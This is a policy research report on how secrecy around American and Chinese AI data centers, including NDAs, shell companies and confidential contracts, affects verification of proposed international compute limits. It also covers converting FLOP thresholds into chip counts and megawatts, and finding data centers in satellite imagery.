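# Data center secrecy and the verification of agreements on AI compute

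## What an agreement on AI compute would require verifiers to check

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Companies often keep their plans for the largest ones quiet by having local officials sign nondisclosure agreements (contracts that forbid a signatory to reveal specified information), buying land through shell companies and keeping their power contracts confidential. This secrecy would conflict with the needs of an international agreement to limit the training of AI models. Each country that joined would want evidence that the others were keeping to the limits, and much of that evidence is in or around data centers. Gathering and judging this evidence is called verification.

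### Why the proposals regulate chips

Most proposed agreements regulate compute, a term for both the capacity of AI chips to do calculations and the amount of calculation done. The amount is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model, and its size is the total FLOP it uses.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI far smarter than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that they would prefer to limit what models can do. They use compute as a proxy because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained,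 while computing operations are fairly easy to define and count.

Chips are also physical, expensive and hard to make. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest AI supercomputers had passed 100,000 chips by early 2025, and that the compute behind the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Very few firms can supply that demand, so verifiers could start counting chips there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

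Compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, though, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so after two years a developer could match an old model with a ninth of the compute. Their draft therefore also restricts research into AI algorithms, which is probably its most contentious part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a run stayed under a limit would not show that the limit was the right one.

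### What exists, and what the drafts would limit

As of early December 2026, no international limit on AI compute is in force, and the following commitments between the United States and China do not cap it. The two countries agreed to an AI dialogue around their May 2026 summit in Beijing, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts that agreement among the summit's most important results. In September they added a channel for handling AI incidents, at a meeting that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

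Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 other countries and the European Commission have gone further, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The think tank IFP has recommended that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

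The specific thresholds come from researchers and advocates. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set thresholds. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. Some cap the speed of a machine as well as the total size of a run. The table converts those speeds into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to reach each speed, using the MIRI draft's rate of 989 trillion operations per second per H100.

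| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Monitors or licenses runs above | Monitors or licenses machines above | Bans machines above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

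The bans differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different purposes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the MIRI draft would forbid training that companies have already done many times. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's model of mid-2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so it would have left the whole industry room to grow in 2025.

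Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100 chips, although some machines have 100,000 chips, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend, and because a cluster that small is slow. They estimate that it would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that pace, it would take about a hundred weeks to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. To prevent evasion by linking many clusters that are each below the threshold, the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, work on a job together or have fast enough connections.

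Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than its total compute. In their worked example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. Auditors would check the share using the company's own logs. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. The method depends on the logs covering all of the company's chips.

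### Completeness, correctness and the three jobs

A party to such an agreement would first declare its AI compute. Under the MIRI draft, it has 120 days to register every cluster above the threshold, listing the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Facilities on the register are declared sites, and all others are undeclared.

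Verifiers then have to check two things, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls completeness and correctness, terms taken from arms control. A. register is complete if it lists every site and chip that belongs on it, and correct if the declared sites and chips are used as their owner has stated. A country could pass either test and fail the other. It might use one data center as declared and hide a second in another province, or declare both and train a forbidden model in one of them.

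A known data center can have hours of chip time that match nothing in its owner's declarations. Baker and colleagues class this as undeclared use, alongside hidden buildings. This report classes it as a failure of correctness because the site is on the register. Inspectors can investigate the discrepancy on site.

Checking that a declaration is complete is harder than checking that it is accurate, because verifiers have no list of undeclared facilities to check against. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no comprehensive process of its own for reliably finding undeclared facilities and relies on tips from national intelligence agencies.

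Koopmanschap and Barten turn the two questions into three practical jobs. The first is tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored facility, which succeeds when every new chip that matters arrives there. The second is finding hidden chips in the existing stock, which succeeds when no facility above the threshold is unknown. Together, these two jobs establish completeness. The third job, preventing misuse of monitored chips, establishes correctness and succeeds when no monitored facility breaks the rules.

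These jobs depend on each other. If tracking keeps new chips out of hidden data centers, the search for hidden sites has to succeed only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Two of the jobs also have a crude fallback. Governments could halt production at the handful of factories that make AI chips, and inspectors who no longer trusted a monitored site could cut its power. The search has no such fallback, and smaller sites are harder to find, with the chance of detection dropping sharply below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the search fails, Koopmanschap and Barten write, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

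Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even though the industry makes new ones so fast that today's stock will soon be a small fraction of the total. The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips somebody has, and a hidden cluster large enough for a forbidden run stays large enough however many monitored chips exist elsewhere. This seems right for a fixed threshold, and the case is stronger if the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would put most of the effort into tracking chips through the supply chain and less into searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

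### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

Someone studying a satellite picture or an electricity bill cannot see FLOP. The limit has to become a number of chips, and then a number of megawatts (MW). The first step is a division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts 740 days would need about 19,800 H100 chips, close to the 20,000 that Parshall gives for the same case. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the faster of the two formats common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes 40% utilization. Each chip then does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 5.1 × 10²² over 740 days (64 million seconds).

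Parshall bases the power estimate on an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Jobs draw about 80% of that in practice, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, so the computers need about 20 megawatts. This is the site's IT power, the electricity it can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and losses. Cooling adds another 60% in Parshall's central case, bringing the total to about 32 megawatts.

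The estimate depends on each assumption. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization, which would raise the total to 42 MW. With 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and the site needs 63 MW. With Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers, the site would need about 19 MW, based on Parshall's figures for them. A verifier who knows only the FLOP limit can therefore estimate the site's size to within a factor of about two in either direction, even if no one tries to hide anything.

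The length of the run matters much more. Under the first set of assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 14.6 million chip-days, so halving the time doubles the number of chips the site must hold.

| Size of run | Over 740 days | Over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 chips, 32 kilowatts | 146 chips, 234 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 198 chips, 316 kilowatts | 1,460 chips, 2.3 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 19,800 chips, 32 MW | 146,000 chips, 234 MW |

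The bottom right corner describes an enormous industrial site, of a kind that companies do build. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual outside estimate, the site could reach 10²⁷ in a little over two months. The top row involves far less power. A run at the MIRI draft's limit, done in 100 days, uses about as much electricity as 200 American homes.

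A cheat who spreads a training run over a longer period can use a smaller building, so the size of site that verifiers must be able to find depends on how long a run can usefully last. The 740 days come from Parshall's formula for the longest run worth starting, which is one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. If a run would take longer than that, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods finishes first. Parshall assumes that a strict treaty would slow yearly growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending, which gives a limit of about two years. At today's pace, which Parshall puts at 1.37 times a year for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, the limit is under 260 days even if spending doesn't grow, and the same run needs at least 56,000 chips and 90 MW. A treaty that succeeded in slowing AI down would therefore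 also make violations easier to hide, because a cheat could take longer over them at a smaller site.

### The public, the home government and foreign states

A data center may be secret to some audiences but not to others. Three audiences matter for verification, and they have very different means of learning about a data center.

The public includes neighbors, journalists, competitors and independent researchers. They can use what somebody has published, filed or photographed. A nondisclosure agreement with a county official mostly limits what this group can learn.

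The home government, meaning the government of the country where the site is located, can compel answers. In the United States, for instance, about 85% of commercial electricity meters are smart meters that record use every hour or every 15 minutes. Parshall notes that constitutional protection against searches is weaker for businesses than for homes, so officials could get this data with an administrative warrant. If the government knows to ask, a confidential electricity contract is not much of an obstacle.

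Foreign states have no such authority. They can use national technical means (a state's own tools, such as satellites, for watching another state without its cooperation) and whatever access the agreement grants. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites work without permission, aircraft need access to the airspace, and power monitoring needs the utility's help. A foreign intelligence service may therefore know a campus's layout better than nearby residents do but be unable to see its electricity bill, which a regulator in the host country could obtain within a week.

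The home government can also be hiding a project of its own. If a private company is cheating, its government and the foreign parties both want to catch it, and both can rely on permits, meter readings and customs records. But if the government runs the secret project, every record it handles is suspect. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft agreement therefore lets both countries run their own verification, and requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it begins.

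Much of the research on detection is about the easier case, in which a government searches its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and Parshall's method searches the American grid using data that American authorities could obtain by order but Chinese authorities could not.

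## What is kept secret when a data center is built, and from whom

American developers hide data centers mainly from the public, and what they hide changes as a project proceeds. At first, neighbors may not know the project exists. By the time the building opens, anyone can see it, but the tenant's name and the equipment inside may still be secret. Reporters and researchers have pieced together the details of a number of these projects from contracts, emails and meeting minutes.

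### Buying the land

Developers usually try to buy land before the seller learns what it is for. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes a case in Mason County, Kentucky, where Timothy Grosser received a generous offer for a 250-acre farm. The people who brought the offer would not name the buyer or the purpose unless he signed an NDA. Grosser refused, and later learned that a company, still unnamed, was scouting for land.

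Data center developers hide their identity at this stage mainly to keep the price down, because they will often pay far more for a site than other buyers. In Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*, Neila Wilson, a data center manager at Visa, says the price rises "exponentially" once the seller knows who the buyer is. Many developers therefore act through a shell company, a firm with no business of its own that signs contracts so that the real buyer's name doesn't appear on them. According to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), NDAs and shell companies can also help a developer win subsidies and play one location off against another.

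This secrecy hinders a verifier little, because land that a shell company has just bought has no chips on it, and installing any will take a year or more.

### Talks with local officials

Before building, a developer needs officials to rezone land, supply water and agree on taxes, so it has to tell them something about its plans. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) limits whom they can tell. Amazon's cloud division signed one with Pima County, Arizona, in March 2023 for a plan code-named Project Blue. Without Amazon's written consent, the county could not reveal even that talks were going on, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). The county could still release documents where public-records law required it, but the Arizona Daily Star reported that it had to give Amazon ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court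 to stop the release.

Amazon's NDAs with two Virginia localities are just as broad, covering any nonpublic information about the company that officials should reasonably see as confidential. Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that agreements in the area often hide a project's size and its demand for energy and water. Some also hide the company's identity. Caroline County blacked out one company's name before releasing the agreement, and an agreement with Culpeper County refers only to "The Company".

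Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000, kept a $1 billion Meta data center quiet for over a year. *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* (Wisconsin Watch, 2026) gives the fullest account. In December 2023 the city's development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC. The NDA didn't mention Meta or a data center, and it barred the corporation from disclosing that the project existed. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC, and in November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center. The tax district agreement did, so a resident who read it could have learned about the data center three months before it became public.

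The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after signing the NDA. A news report named Meta as the likely owner in April, and Meta confirmed it in December, two years after the NDA. The data center should open in 2027, about two years after the public learned about the building and at least one year after it learned who the owner was.

A shell company can also expose a project if it is used in more than one city. Balloonist LLC signed another NDA two months later with Menomonie, on the other side of the state. Anyone who worked out who was behind the company in one city had a strong clue to who was behind the project in the other.

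Code names serve a similar purpose in government paperwork. In Minnesota, Hermantown officials called their proposal Project Loon, and Meta's data center in Rosemount was Project Bigfoot. A state senator recalled in Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* that a company employee attended public meetings there under the alias "Ken Confidential".

Some elected officials are told no more than their voters. Ashley Grimm, a commissioner in the county that includes Hermantown, learned that colleagues had known about Project Loon six months before the public did. According to Wisconsin Watch, staff in one New Mexico county negotiated a $165 billion project under an NDA without telling the elected officials.

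Officials can also keep a project quiet without signing an NDA. In DeForest, Wisconsin, village staff were planning strategy with the developer QTS and the local electricity company by March 2025, seven months before they announced a $12 billion proposal. The village planner discussed with QTS when to seek approvals, and conceded that it would be hard to seek them without giving any details. Wisconsin Watch found no NDA there, only emails that a group of opponents had obtained.

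### How common the agreements are

The broadest count of NDAs comes from Virginia, where University of Mary Washington sociologist Eric Bonds and the student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

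News reports often misstate what the study counted. Wisconsin Watch writes that 25 of 31 *projects* had NDAs, while Bisnow writes that 25 of 31 *officials* had signed them. A county with a single NDA may have a dozen data centers, so the study cannot show what share of projects began in secret.

The count may be too high, since some of Amazon's agreements may have concerned its warehouses, as the researchers noted. It may also be too low, since localities do not always release their NDAs. The Franklin News-Post reports that Orange County, Virginia, at first withheld two from a resident who asked for them, citing an exemption for companies' proprietary information.

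In Wisconsin, reporters looked at the seven largest pending projects, together worth more than $57 billion, and found NDAs in four communities. Menomonie announced its project 17 months after signing, and news reports about Kenosha's appeared six months after signing. Janesville signed its NDA two months after announcing that developers had approached it, so the agreement kept the negotiations secret, but not the plan's existence. The town of Beloit later became the fifth community with an NDA, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

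Even this careful investigation probably missed some confidentiality agreements. Port Washington, where OpenAI and its partners are building a $15 billion data center, told Wisconsin Watch that it had signed no NDA. But OpenAI's partners had signed two confidentiality agreements with a state economic development agency for a Wisconsin project, apparently the same one (Saxena 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Asking only the city would not have revealed these agreements with the state.

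The Louisiana evidence covers more officials but is less specific to data centers. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, an NPR story from August 2026, reports that the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, for projects of various kinds. One set concerned a site in Rapides Parish that the agreements called Project Lightning or Project Pixel. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed these NDAs, the earliest of which date from December 2024. The state announced the project in May 2026, after the board had approved it.

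This site will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, enough to reach the highest limit in any proposed agreement. On the same assumptions as before, that could power about 187,000 H100 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 11 weeks. The developer, Applied Digital, expects to start operating as early as mid-2027, so residents of a town of about 1,000 people had roughly a year's official notice.

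Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that officials in Louisiana kept Amazon's $12 billion project in Shreveport and Bossier Parish secret until the governor announced it in February 2026. A resident had earlier asked the mayor, state senators and representatives about it, but none would answer because all had signed NDAs.

The three investigations are good evidence that NDAs are normal for large American data centers, but much weaker evidence about how often secrecy succeeds. Investigators either sent requests to places where they already knew of a project or looked into projects that had come to light, so they could not have found one that stayed hidden. The large projects in Wisconsin and Louisiana all became public before they opened, which is mildly reassuring. But these were commercial projects that needed public approvals, and a government hiding a data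 center from a treaty partner could skip much of that process.

### Water, power and the tenant's name

Once a developer files its plans, the data center's location is public, but some of the figures often remain secret. When Hermantown's project reached the permit stage, the public knew that it would cover more than 200 acres, with 1.8 million square feet of buildings, but not how much power and water it would use or which company would occupy it.

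Water contracts have caused several of the disputes. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes two agreements that the station obtained from the Douglasville-Douglas County Water and Sewer Authority in Georgia. One was a development agreement with even the company's name blacked out, and the other was a Google agreement with page after page of redactions. WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reports that a water authority in Virginia blocked out part of its contract with Google because it had signed an NDA.

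A judge ruled for disclosure in what appears to be the same Virginia case. According to a news report carried by the Virginia Coalition for Open Government, the final contracts promised 2 million gallons of water a day, rising to 8 million if the site expands. Such figures help a verifier because almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, and many data centers evaporate water to remove it. Water use is only a rough guide to computing, though, because closed-loop cooling systems use much less water for the same computing. Developers often keep power contracts confidential too.

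The tenant's name can stay secret longest. Many data centers belong to developers that lease them to technology companies, and Bisnow reports that many developers have signed NDAs that stop them from naming the tenant even after they have announced the project. Leasing also makes it hard to count the sites one company uses. The Daily Herald reports that one commercial tracker counts 449 Amazon data centers while another counts 364 facilities, and that researchers consider a complete count impossible because Amazon's agreements with its landlords are generally private.

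The two trackers may define a data center differently, but a gap of almost a quarter for one of the best-known companies suggests that public sources alone could not confirm a company's declaration. A verifier might find all of these buildings and still not know which company's chips are in them.

### Why developers want secrecy

Developers and officials most often cite competition as the reason for secrecy. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Wisconsin Watch that a company does not want rivals to know where it is going or how fast. Towns also compete with each other, and Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, says in Saxena's article that an NDA keeps nearby towns from learning which properties a developer is considering.

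Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that NDAs spread information, because companies will share more with more officials if those officials have promised to keep quiet. This is plausible for officials, but NDAs don't give residents any more information.

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gives a legal reason for having officials sign NDAs. The company's shares trade publicly, so news of a big new campus could move the price. An official who traded on that news, or passed it to someone who did, could break insider-trading law without realizing it, and the NDA warns officials of that risk. Cummins also told NPR that the agreements feel "sneaky" to people and that he would love to stop using them.

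The insider-trading argument is stronger for a small company than a large one. A $3.6 billion campus is major news for Applied Digital's shareholders, but not for Amazon's or Microsoft's. Amazon and Microsoft have since stopped asking officials for NDAs. The argument also doesn't justify withholding information after a company has announced the project. In Rapides Parish, however, officials and company representatives told a town hall in June 2026, after the announcement, that they would not release the environmental study.

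Critics mostly accept that companies have some legitimate secrets, but they object that the secrecy agreements are too broad. Uphaus cites a 2022 report by the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, which argues that officials should protect proprietary information but that the agreements often also cover every discussion and offer. David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, says secrecy gives developers an advantage as they go from county to county looking for the best deal.

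Some places have not used NDAs. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana is getting a $10 billion data center, and its president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use them. The parish put its power and water agreements, land appraisals and the signed contract on its website. This shows that the business does not require NDAs, at least at that scale, though one example cannot show that every project could go ahead with this much openness.

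Executives also say that the secrecy is temporary. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, told a Bisnow conference that the public approval process exposes everything about a proposed data center, even when there is an NDA. But the Hermantown project reached the permit stage with no public figure for its power demand. Most of the reasons developers give for secrecy do expire. Land prices stop mattering once the developer owns the land, and rival towns stop mattering once it has chosen a site. The exceptions are a tenant's wish to hide its capacity from competitors and a company's wish to protect the design of its buildings, which can last indefinitely.

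### What Microsoft and its rivals have agreed to disclose

In March 2026 Microsoft became the first big technology company to say it would stop using NDAs with local governments. In *Putting communities first*, the company says it is looking for active NDAs worldwide and contacting the governments concerned to end them.

Microsoft will still use NDAs when it buys land privately, according to GeekWire, and will keep protecting trade secrets and the design of its data centers. When a building permit requires detailed specifications or security plans, it will ask the local government to withhold them from public-records requests wherever the law allows.

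Microsoft's policy against using NDAs is voluntary, and a water policy advocate quoted in WisBusiness' *Water policy advocate calls for more transparency around data center projects* points out that the company could change it at any time. The policy may also reduce secrecy less than it seems to. Microsoft signed no NDA in Caledonia, Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026), yet GeekWire reports that residents there complained about secrecy, and the company withdrew its proposal.

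At an Ohio hearing in the spring, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise. Huamani (2026) reports in *'It's impossible to build without them'* that by late October, with data centers an issue in the midterm elections, Amazon and Google had said they no longer required NDAs from officials, and Meta was reviewing its use of them. OpenAI followed in November. Novaknown noted in early October that Amazon had not said whether it had released governments from agreements they had already signed. Saxena adds that the pledges do not always cover agreements that a company's partners or contractors sign.

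These concessions matter to residents, who may now learn which company is coming, and where, before their council votes. A foreign government with satellites would gain less, mostly learning the company's name sooner. The building's design and the equipment inside would be hardest for it to learn about from outside, and Microsoft has said it will keep protecting that information.

### What China announces

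China's central government publicizes its plans for data centers. In February 2022 it launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a national project to process data from the crowded east in the west, where renewable electricity is plentiful and the weather is cooler. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the project through official documents, which list eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centers and set a 2025 target for national computing capacity of 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A government map shows where the hubs and clusters are.

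Foreign researchers can reach these documents. Hanso, who works at a think tank in Estonia, cites Chinese planning papers, ministry notices and local government pages, many through archived copies. Some of the pages identify who uses a site. The city of Wuhu, for instance, announced that DeepSeek's model was running on its cluster, a detail that an American landlord might have promised not to reveal.

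The national figures are of limited use to a verifier. One count found 633 large data centers in China in 2023, along with 60 "intelligent computing centers". A verifier could compare a Chinese declaration with these totals and ask about any big gap, but the totals don't show where the buildings are or what is in them. The 300-exaflop target is measured in 32-bit arithmetic, while training commonly uses shorter numbers. Chips differ greatly in how much faster they run with shorter numbers, so nobody can convert the target into H100-equivalents without knowing which chips China counted.

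The two countries' records also have different shortcomings. American reporters obtained contracts and emails from reluctant local governments, sometimes with a court's help. Chinese planning documents are easier to get, but they contain only what the government decided to publish.

### When each secret ends

The times in this table come from the American cases. The secrets that hamper verification most are the ones with no fixed end.

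| What is secret | How developers and officials hide it | When the secret normally ends | Verification task it hampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| That someone plans to build | NDAs with landowners and officials | At the announcement, 14 to 17 months after the first known NDA in Beaver Dam, Menomonie and Rapides Parish | Early warning of new sites |
| That the project is a data center | Code names and vague agendas | At the announcement or the first detailed public filing | Deciding which building sites to watch |
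| The company behind it | Shell companies and redacted names | After 16 months through a news report in Beaver Dam, and 24 months through Meta itself | Matching a site to an owner's declaration |
| Water and power figures | Redacted or confidential contracts | Sometimes at approval, sometimes only after a court ruling | Estimating how many chips a site can run |
| The tenant | Private leases, and NDAs between developer and tenant | When the tenant agrees, which may be never | Establishing who uses the chips |
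| Building design and equipment | Trade-secret protection | No fixed end | Estimating capacity and checking declared chips |

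## Finding data centers in satellite images

Satellites can photograph a data center under construction even if the project is covered by a nondisclosure agreement. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and for much of that time anyone with recent images of the site can see the work. Locating the site is harder than monitoring it.

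### From cleared land to cooling fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds sites for its public database of large AI data centers. When staff know only a site's city or county, they search Google Earth and free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers a square 10 meters on a side, so the images are too coarse to identify a machine, but they easily show that somebody has cleared a field. A 200-acre site like the one in Hermantown fills about 8,000 pixels.

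The satellites photograph the same ground often, so a searcher can compare this month's images with last year's. The Center for Progressive Reform (CPR, 2026) wrote code that downloads images of a chosen data center from two dates. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov detected the start of construction at 19 sites, but a large loss of vegetation at only 14. A search for vegetation loss alone could therefore miss some sites, especially in dry country. It would also pick up new roads, housing estates and solar farms.

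To tell a data center from these, the searcher needs images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less. A diesel generator the size of a shipping container covers less than a third of one Sentinel-2 pixel, but about 115 pixels at 50 centimeters. A warehouse can have the same huge footprint and the same flat, pale roof as a data center, so Epoch AI looks for three features around the building:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the machinery to remove it usually spills out onto the roof or the surrounding ground. Cooling towers are blocks with a few large round fan openings, and air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans. A warehouse needs far less cooling for its size.
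- **Backup generators.** These are narrow boxes in evenly spaced rows along the walls of the building. They have no fans on top, which distinguishes them from chillers. A warehouse has trucks and loading bays along its walls instead.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually a gray slab with transformers and steel frames on it. Chinese substations are often inside a building, so the searcher has to look for the cables coming out. A warehouse seldom needs enough power to have its own.

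No single feature is conclusive, since a substation next to a data center may serve other customers. Epoch AI uses counts of the small fans on chillers to estimate a site's capacity, which requires images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer.

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent, sharp image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A government can easily afford to check a hundred suspicious sites at these prices, but they matter more to volunteers and to anyone who wants to photograph a whole country.

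### How a news report led to Amazon's buildings in Mississippi

Epoch AI found Amazon data centers in Mississippi after the *New York Times* reported that the company had sites in Madison County. Epoch AI's staff looked at satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could have been data centers. They compared these with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the designs matched.

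From the news report, the searchers knew which county to search and which company's design to look for. Code names and shell companies hide both the county and the company.

Without the first clue, the search area is much larger. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers. Mississippi is about 65 times as large, and the 48 contiguous states are over 4,000 times as large. At $15 per square kilometer, sharp images would cost about $29,000 for the county, $1.9 million for the state, and $120 million for the 48 states. A large government could afford $120 million, but its analysts would have to look through thousands of times as many buildings as in the county. Free images reduce the cost by showing where construction has begun, though a big country has many construction sites.

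Searchers have no official list of data centers. Planned power plants, by contrast, appear in public queues that anyone can download, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, a company that tracks both.

Losing the second clue matters less when a company builds in a place already known for data centers. While looking for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. Data centers tend to cluster where power and fiber-optic cables are plentiful, so a tip about one company's site can lead to other companies' sites nearby. A government hiding a data center from a treaty partner would have good reason to build elsewhere and to avoid any company's standard design.

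A late tip about a data center delays the verifier more than it reduces the available evidence. Satellite operators keep old images, which are easier to get than new ones, so a verifier who learns of a site after two years can often still review its construction from the start.

### What images showed at Ajman

Satellite images are most convincing when someone has already identified the site. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. The table compares the company's statements with the images.

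| Date | What Khazna announced | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing | Two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units |
| October 2024 | It had broken ground and would be operating by the third quarter of 2025 | An outlined perimeter and disturbed soil, consistent with breaking ground |
| April 2025 | The steel structures were complete, and the first phase would be finished in December 2026 | Foundations still incomplete on April 3, 18 days before the announcement |
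| August 2025 | | Steel framing at most nearly complete, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

The April announcement was almost certainly wrong if read in the ordinary sense, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Images from late May and June show foundation work still under way, so it is unlikely that builders made rapid progress in the 18 days after the first April image. Khazna's original opening date was also unrealistic, and the company had postponed it by April.

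The Ajman images showed that a company had exaggerated its progress. A country breaking a compute limit would want to understate its progress, but comparing claims with images would work there too. If a government declared that a site would stay empty until 2028, images of chillers going onto the roof in 2026 would give inspectors a reason to visit.

Satellite images can show the construction stage of each building at a site. Epoch AI reports in its entry for *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* that three buildings look complete, a fourth is an unfinished shell with 17 cooling units on its roof, and a fifth is only a foundation outline.

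The first Ajman image shows work on the site in May 2024, five months before the announcement. But an analyst who came across the two fenced yards then could not have known that they would become a data center, because that interpretation depended on the later announcement.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type the chips are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that analysts can use the images to verify construction and visible equipment and to make broad estimates of capacity, even though the images cannot show chips.

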